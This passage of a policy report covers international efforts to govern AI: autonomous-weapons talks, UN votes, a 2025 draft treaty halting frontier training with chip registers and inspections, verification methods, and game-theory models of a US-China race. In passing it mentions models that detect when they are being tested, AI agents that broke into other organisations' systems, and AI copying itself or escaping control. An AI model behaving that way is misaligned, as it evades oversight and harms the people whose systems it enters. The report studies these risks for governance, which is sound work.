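The final decision requires the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide its legal form after the drafting. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

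The result is a small step forward, because the experts previously had to write only elements of an instrument and now have to write a whole one. The Swiss government called it a "significant step forward", but Russia and the United States can use the same veto in 2028. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

### What the votes in New York hide

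Human Rights Watch (2024) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations. The CCW's members have agreed on bans by consensus before, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which armies had not yet come to depend on. Their latest protocol, from 2003, deals with unexploded weapons left behind after a war.

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The figures come from Løvold's October article and reports by Stop Killer Robots, including *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

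| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | That the UN collect governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | That all UN members hold talks in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | That the CCW finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly votes again a few weeks later, and the totals change because some delegations miss one of the votes.

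Support held up even as the requests became stronger. The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 but was one of five countries that voted against it in the committee in 2026, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Russia has voted no every year. In the full Assembly in 2023, India voted no and China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch. India argued that the subject belonged in the CCW. Neither India nor China voted no in the committee in 2026.

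Fewer states supported a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution, which asked for "an instrument" that could be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about half of the UN's members, that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules in Geneva, though none of the four had voted against the resolution three weeks earlier. France wanted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Even without Russia, therefore, several countries with advanced armed forces would have opposed a strong treaty.

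### Voluntary promises on military AI

In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. These countries promise to review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration bans nothing and has no procedure for checking compliance.

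A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

On 20 November, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over the mandate, the US Treasury secretary described an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. If his account is right, the United States accepted the principle of human involvement in that understanding while opposing a binding rule on it.

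### A treaty without the main military powers

Some campaign groups now want governments to leave the CCW and start again elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Willing governments have done this twice. After the CCW failed to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited supporters of a ban to write their own treaty, and they finished it in under a year. Norway did the same when the CCW could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006, which led to a treaty in 2008. More than 160 countries belong to the landmine treaty and more than 110 to the cluster munitions treaty.

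States can also get around a veto by taking a treaty to the General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it a few days later.

One objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel would stay out. None of them has joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties. Without them, the treaty would mostly bind countries that have fewer autonomous weapons to give up, and might leave its members at a disadvantage in a war against a non-member.

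The landmine treaty did affect some countries that never joined. The United States stopped producing antipersonnel mines in the 1990s and has hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991. Allies that had joined, including Norway and Italy, had the United States remove its stockpiles from their territory. More than 50 countries once made these mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

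Some of these changes began before the treaties. The United States, for example, banned exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, so the campaign against mines may have mattered as much as the treaty it produced.

Restraint in the use of antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions also weakened when a major war began. Russia has used both heavily in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a transfer of antipersonnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also shows the limits of such bans, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its weapons because of it.

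Autonomous weapons are probably harder for states to give up than landmines but easier than nuclear weapons. Armies could give up mines partly because they had other ways to defend a position. They expect much more from autonomy, which lets a drone keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Several of America's closest allies also resist binding rules, so they are unlikely to press Washington as they did over mines.

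A treaty could have more influence on autonomous attacks against people than on autonomous weapons in general. Many governments already find such attacks hard to justify, and a ban on them would still allow missile defences. But public pressure works only if outsiders can tell who has broken the rule. Investigators can identify a landmine from its fragments, while a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. The army that launched the drone usually holds the records that would show this.

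## Proposals for a treaty limiting advanced AI, with inspections

No treaty limits how powerful AI models may become, and governments are not negotiating one. Researchers, campaigners and former officials have written proposals for one. The most detailed is a draft agreement from 2025 that would stop the largest training runs worldwide and send inspectors into data centres.

A treaty limiting advanced AI would work only if each side could verify that the other was complying. Verifying compliance may be easier than for autonomous weapons, because training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

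### Four designs and their supporters

One design is an agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. António Guterres supported the idea in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a candidate to succeed him as UN Secretary-General called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes developing the agency from the AI summits and the network of testing institutes. It would write safety standards, help spread AI's benefits and inspect data centres. Such an agency could check whether developers follow whatever rules governments agree on, and would not have to ban anything.

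Another design is a short list of "red lines", or banned uses and capabilities of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on a list by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly. Its examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. Governments had not agreed on a list by early December, though the American and Chinese statements of 2024 on nuclear weapons cover one item. Red lines require less of governments than a general limit on training, but some are harder to check. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need an evaluation to find out whether a model can copy itself, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

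Governments could also build the most advanced AI together in a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Proposals differ mainly in who may join and whether anyone else may compete. A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would make one multinational consortium the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead includes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Such a partnership would be easier to set up, but it would leave China to build its own.

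The fourth design would halt the most advanced training. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Miotti argued for a ban again in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI has won support for a "trust but verify" international ban from Canadian members of parliament in several parties, including the Bloc Québécois.

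More proposals appeared in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the chemical weapons watchdog, pointed to existing controls on nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) urged international lawyers to act on technology executives' warnings. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

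Not all supporters of stricter rules think a halt is realistic. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, doubts that anyone can slow the race and looks for oversight that does not need the industry's permission. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination in a September 2026 statement, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

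### The 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) supply much of the practical detail that other proposals lack. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft agreement has 15 articles, each with a commentary and examples from earlier treaties.

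The United States and China would sign first and then bring in other countries. All would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the draft's practical limits are on training compute.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
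| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

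An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips, monitor training and keep the list of approved techniques. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This power would allow a faster response to a new training method than a diplomatic conference could provide.

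Countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it into a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. If one member suspected another of cheating, the response could escalate in four steps:

1. The accused country acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. The Council can order an inspection, and the country must let inspectors into the site within 24 hours.
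3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

The fourth step also applies to countries outside the agreement. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Each country would punish its own researchers for prohibited work.

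The Council must agree unanimously to an inspection, so China or the United States could veto one on its own territory, and the draft does not solve this problem. The draft borrows the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under MIRI's version, a country whose request was refused would have to rely on its own intelligence services, and would probably assume that the other country was violating the treaty.

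MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, describes how the two countries might reach binding limits in stages. They would begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would open secure communication channels, tell each other about their most capable systems and give notice of major training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing ways to check on each other. The incident channel they agreed on in September belongs to the second stage, but they have not announced the first-stage promise about cyberattacks.

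### Why 16 chips matter

A limit of 16 chips seems strangely low when a large data centre holds more than 100,000. The reason is how long a given number of chips would take to reach the prohibited amount of training:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an H100 in a large training run, about 290 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need about seven hours, and 16 chips about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and more efficient use of the hardware.

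If countries had to register only clusters of more than 1,000 chips, someone could put 1,000 in an unregistered warehouse and finish a prohibited training run in 29 days. If the limit were 16 chips, they would have to wait years or secretly link about 18 small clusters, which the draft also forbids. The lower limit would affect few private individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

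But the calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table applies this rate to a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

| Years later | Training compute needed | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
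| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 97 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 32 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 11 | 67 days |

After three years, a cluster too small to require registration could produce the same model in about two months. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor gaming computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own.

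The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

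The plan is weakest at controlling research into better algorithms. A researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The plan also assumes that people do the research, although companies already use AI to build their next models. A treaty that limited training but let existing models run freely might not stop those models from improving the algorithms.

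### How inspectors could check

Inspections would first require a register of chips, because inspectors cannot check hardware they don't know about. This is feasible for new chips because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Besides TSMC, they include Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. The suppliers already keep sales records, but no international register exists, and China is building its own supply chain.

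Older chips are harder to find. Intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 or more H100s by their size and power use, according to Scher and colleagues, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be very difficult to detect. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number of chips already smuggled into China is more than 2,000 times the 290 in the example, so a register that missed even a tiny share of them could miss a prohibited run.

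Inspectors would then visit the registered data centres. Companies already have security cameras there, but inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The cameras would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips, or changed the cables between them. To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine chips picked at random.

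Random checks can detect tampering without an inspection of every chip. If a company had tampered with 1% of the chips in a large data centre, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. This assumes that the inspector can recognise a tampered chip, which would be easier if every chip had a unique identity that nobody could forge. Governments would also have to train inspectors and agree on their right to enter data centres, since no international body has such inspectors or right of entry today.

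The draft allows chips to run old models, but the same chips can also train new ones, and inspectors could not tell which they were doing by looking at them. Operators would therefore declare what their chips had worked on, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results matched. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does.

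Cloud companies already collect some information about what their customers run, but a foreign government would want stronger proof. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors can reliably repeat work from a frontier data centre without seeing the company's secrets. A long-term alternative is to build the checks into the chips. In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand covert tampering by a capable government. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Until such features exist, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres or have the chips switched off.

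Intelligence services and whistleblowers would help uncover what owners had not declared. Satellites can spot a new power line or cooling plant, and an engineer may know about a project that satellites cannot see. Existing whistleblower protections in EU and Californian law would not help a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors, or an American one who revealed classified work. The draft would require members to offer such people asylum and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. Governments would have to pass these protections into law and find ways to share intelligence without exposing their sources.

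None of these methods has to be perfect if a country uses several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ones. If they were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. The real figure would be lower, because a government that can fool one method can often fool others. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against someone determined to defeat them.

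### What nuclear inspectors can do

The IAEA shows that long-term international inspection is possible. Its inspectors check a country's records against the nuclear material they find, take samples and seal containers. The agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

IAEA inspectors originally concentrated on what a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and look for traces of undeclared material. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary. nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026) reports that the planned nuclear deal between the United States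 and Saudi Arabia leaves it out. The US government is therefore not insisting on the strongest inspections even from a country that wants its technology.

South Africa is one of the agency's successes. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons but dismantled them and joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991. It then gave access to its sites and production records to inspectors, who compared the uranium it declared with what its enrichment plant could have made and found no sign that any was missing. The inspection worked largely because the government wanted to prove it had disarmed.

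North Korea reported in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more times than it admitted. The IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed, and North Korea refused. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. The inspectors had detected the deception, but governments could not agree on a response that would stop North Korea.

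AI would be easier to inspect than nuclear material in some ways and harder in others.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No | No, and a new factory takes years to build | Yes, often within hours |
| What gives it away? | Radiation and chemical traces | Sales records, heat and electricity use | Almost nothing |
| How much is dangerous? | A roughly fixed amount | Less each year, as algorithms improve | One copy |

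A model with a trillion parameters can fit on a drive the size of a phone. No inspector could find every copy, so MIRI's draft tries to prevent dangerous models from being trained. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. He is right about model weights, but chips are easier to control because they are physical objects made in a few factories, and governments already restrict their export.

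The comparison with the IAEA has another weakness. An AI agency would need its greatest access in the United States and China. Both are among the five recognised nuclear powers that the NPT allows to keep their weapons, and these five accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer.

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Two rivals with little trust in each other eventually let inspectors onto military sites. The Soviet Union had objected to on-site inspections for decades, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles then allowed 13 years of inspections, and the START treaty of 1991 led to hundreds more. But the United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range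 nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### Would a halt cost too much?

A long halt would give up the benefits that new models might bring, including faster medical research. Scher and colleagues accept this, and also expect losses for the AI industry and financial markets. They argue that people could keep using today's models, and that researchers could still build specialised systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. The losses would still be larger than this suggests, because the ban on designing more efficient chips would keep existing AI more expensive than it needs to be, including for users such as hospitals that don't want frontier models.

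Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, because governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000, or that companies will learn to control such systems as they build them, could reasonably prefer inspections without a ban.

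Another objection is that governments could wait until AI becomes clearly dangerous and stop then. The reply is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and that chips will be harder to track once there are more of them. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor everyone who ran it, which is much more intrusive than monitoring training. These are good reasons to start the register now, but less persuasive reasons to start the ban now, because a register would make a later halt possible and be much less burdensome than a ban.

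### Who would hold the power?

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China a veto over the most important decisions about AI. Other countries could join the discussion but could not change the agreement, even though they would have to follow it. Guterres has asked for a "globally inclusive" framework, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), and MIRI's draft would be nearly the opposite. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, part of a sister draft on the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders, would instead let a conference of all the member states set policy and elect the council. This would be fairer to smaller countries, but the United States and China might refuse to let others decide what happens in their data centres.

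Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing within their own countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that the present course is worse, because a successful race to superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose narrow legal powers and more transparency as safeguards. These would protect people better in a country with independent courts than in China, where the government could use the same records to watch its critics. The danger would be greatest with a joint laboratory that had no competitors, because whoever controlled it would control the most powerful AI in the world.

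### Secret projects and the use of force

A country might sign the treaty and secretly continue developing advanced AI. Supporters reply that a large project needs chips, power and hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. This argument is convincing for a data centre with 100,000 chips but much less so for 290 chips in a military base, so the proposal also depends heavily on slowing progress in algorithms.

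The most alarming part of MIRI's draft is that it permits attacks on data centres, citing a state's right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would dispute this justification, because the article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A government could also use the rule as a pretext for attacking a rival.

Scher and colleagues respond that a government that believed a foreign project might kill everyone would attack it anyway. Written rules could at least require it to try sanctions first, explain its reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop once the project had ended. They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent. But Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after those strikes, which left other countries knowing less about its uranium. An attack on a data centre could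 destroy the chips but leave copies of the model elsewhere, with no inspectors to look for them.

Force would also be hardest to use between the United States and China, where it would matter most. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. If one cheated, the main penalty would be that the other resumed training too.

Scher and colleagues still concluded in the July 2026 version of their paper that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement. Public opinion may be more favourable to a milder one. In an October poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but the poll had no question about whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

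## What stops nations from coordinating

Governments have set up many ways to work together on AI since 2023. Yet no arrangement that includes both the United States and China can check whether either country keeps its promises or penalise it for breaking them. The table compares the main international cases by the five functions of an international body: assessing evidence, setting standards, coordinating, verifying and enforcing.

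| Case | Members | Binding? | Functions | Sanctions | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 91 countries and organisations endorsed the 2026 declaration | No | Assess evidence, coordinate | None | Both |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | No | Set standards | None | Companies from both |
| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | No | Set standards, coordinate | None | United States only |
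| EU AI Act | 27 countries | Yes | All five, within the EU | Fines and removal from the market | Neither, but their companies must comply to sell there |
| ISO and IEC standards | National standards bodies | Only if a law or contract requires them | Set standards | None | Both |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one of which had ratified by late October 2026 | Once in force | Set standards, coordinate | None | The United States has signed but not ratified |
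| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories | Once in force, but with no announced limits on AI | Coordinate | None announced | China only |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | No | Assess evidence, coordinate | None | Both, though the United States voted against the panel's members |
| US–China dialogue | Two countries | No | Coordinate | None | Both |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 parties to the weapons convention | Not yet decided | Set standards | None | Both |

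The EU can fine companies under its AI Act because its member states had already given its institutions power over a shared market. It did not need consent from the United States or China, but the Act cannot stop either country's government from trying to build the most powerful AI first.

### The incentive to race

Suppose countries A and B can each either race or restrain themselves by holding back more powerful models until they are safer. Each pair of numbers in the table below shows how good an outcome is for A and then for B. The numbers are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

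| Choice | Without shared risk | With shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A races | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Only B races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without shared risk, nations A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B restrains, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraining, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither raced.

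The right-hand column subtracts 2 from both countries whenever anyone races, because an AI that escapes human control could harm them both. Now A would rather restrain if B does, since 3 is better than 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, because holding back would not remove the danger and would leave A behind. A's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that B will restrain:

A's average payoff from restraint = 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

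A's average payoff from racing = 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

Restraint is the better choice if *p* is above one half. This is a trust dilemma. Each country does what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

A bigger shared loss makes restraint easier. If the loss is *L* instead of 2, restraint is A's better choice when *p* is greater than 1/*L*. With a loss of 4, A needs to think B is more than 25% likely to show restraint. With a loss of 1 or less, restraint is not the better choice even if A is certain that B will do the same.

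Nobody knows the real loss, so governments have to act on the loss they expect. If government A expects a loss of 4 but government B expects only 1, B will race, and A will race too if it knows what B expects. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race.

### Which game are the United States and China in?

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because no state would survive a disaster that ends humanity. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise call mutual restraint the rational choice for each country.

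*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. But the formula leaves out catastrophes that hurt both countries, and the race follows from that omission. The model may still describe how some officials think.

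*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on the harm from losing control of it, how far ahead one country is, the advantage of winning, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Both countries may pause, both may race, either of these outcomes may be stable, or the leader may pause while the country behind keeps going.

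The two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A smaller prize for winning and moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible both make a pause more likely. Roussel and colleagues get these results by assuming a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, a figure they base on surveys of experts. They accept that the conditions for a halt currently look limited, but think those conditions are improving as more people worry about AI. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

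The American and Chinese statements in 2024 on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons fit neither game. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not how to enforce it. Each already thought the policy was in its own interest. An agreement of this kind needs little trust, but it covers only what both countries would do anyway.

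### What verification adds

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can have a safety pact without trust if each has enough confidence that something is holding the other back. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

With these payoffs, verification could let a country choose restraint with less confidence that its rival will do the same. Suppose a country that cheats has a one-in-three chance of being caught early, in which case the other country starts racing too and both get the payoffs for a mutual race. With shared risk, restraint is then A's better choice if A thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will restrain, down from 50%. The threshold falls because the chance of a cheat being caught early reduces both A's expected loss if B cheats and A's expected gain from cheating.

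Verification could support an agreement even between governments that see no shared danger. In that case, cheating while the other country shows restraint is worth 4 if undetected and 1 if detected. With a one-in-three chance of detection, cheating is worth 3 on average, the same as restraint, and with any higher chance it is worth less.

These results depend on inspectors finding a violation while there is still time to respond. Discovering a secret project after the model is finished would do much less good. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that verification can stabilize real agreements by making it harder for a cheater to build a large lead.

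### What the model leaves out

The two countries in the model are equal and choose only once. Real governments watch each other for years and can respond to what they see, which makes cooperation easier if they value the future. But a country that falls behind may take more risks to catch up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with a game played over many rounds. An unsafe choice always earned more points in a single round, but each one added to the player's risk of losing everything. Two players who always chose safety would average 59 points each, while two who never did would average 68 before accounting for that risk. Two players would therefore do better by both always choosing safety once the risk passed about 13%, yet players who fell behind were drawn towards unsafe choices. Players in the game risked only their own points.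 A real country might be even more reckless, because other countries would bear part of the harm.

The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. In practice, companies set much of the pace of AI development, and a government may not know what its own companies are doing. The model leaves out third countries, which could host data centres for a developer trying to avoid the rules.

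### Six further obstacles

Even governments that want to cooperate disagree about what the danger is. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, but the New Delhi declaration in 2026 did not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts this lack of consensus with the unified response to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. American and Chinese officials each see the other country as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

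Governments share some common ground. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that the testing institutes and NIST have narrowed their work to cybersecurity and alignment, which means getting AI to behave as people intend. That leaves out privacy and bias, but cybersecurity and alignment are the subjects on which governments most readily accept that a catastrophe could threaten national security.

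Agreements also often leave things out for reasons of national security, as the Council of Europe's convention does with its exceptions for defence and national security. Such exclusions make a treaty easier to sign, but military advantage is one of the main reasons countries race to develop AI, so a country that restrains its companies while its army continues in secret will not reassure other countries.

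Many poorer countries worry that rich ones will use safety as an excuse to keep them from getting AI. Pakistan raised this concern at the Security Council in September 2026. The fear is reasonable, since American export controls already determine which countries can buy the best chips. Poorer countries are therefore likely to resist proposals to limit AI that offer them nothing in return, even if their governments accept that the risks are real.

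Rival blocs make it harder to build on existing agreements. China could join the Council of Europe's convention only if every party agreed, and WAICO has no Western members. Each organisation could write sensible rules and still have no influence over the other's members.

A dispute between a regulator and a company can turn into one between governments, as when President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google. But companies do not always oppose coordination. Anthropic and OpenAI say they would support a simultaneous, verified pause, which is close to the recommendation drawn from the race model.

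The last obstacle is that treaties can take effect too slowly to keep up with AI. Governments adopted the Council of Europe's convention in May 2024, and it was still not in force 29 months later. One estimate is that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, developers could match a May 2024 model 29 months later with about a fourteenth of the computing. A fixed limit on training compute written into a treaty in 2024 would therefore allow far stronger models by the time it took effect.

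A crisis might overcome several of these obstacles at once. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may be politically possible only after a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing has become too great to ignore. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 offer some support for this view. Within about three months, the Security Council had discussed frontier AI and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel. But neither step limited what developers could build, so a binding agreement might require a much worse accident and might then come too late.

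### Do treaties change what countries do?

The largest study of this question took ten years and appeared in 2022 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Steven Hoffman's team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team converted the results to a common statistical scale and combined those from the 82 better studies.

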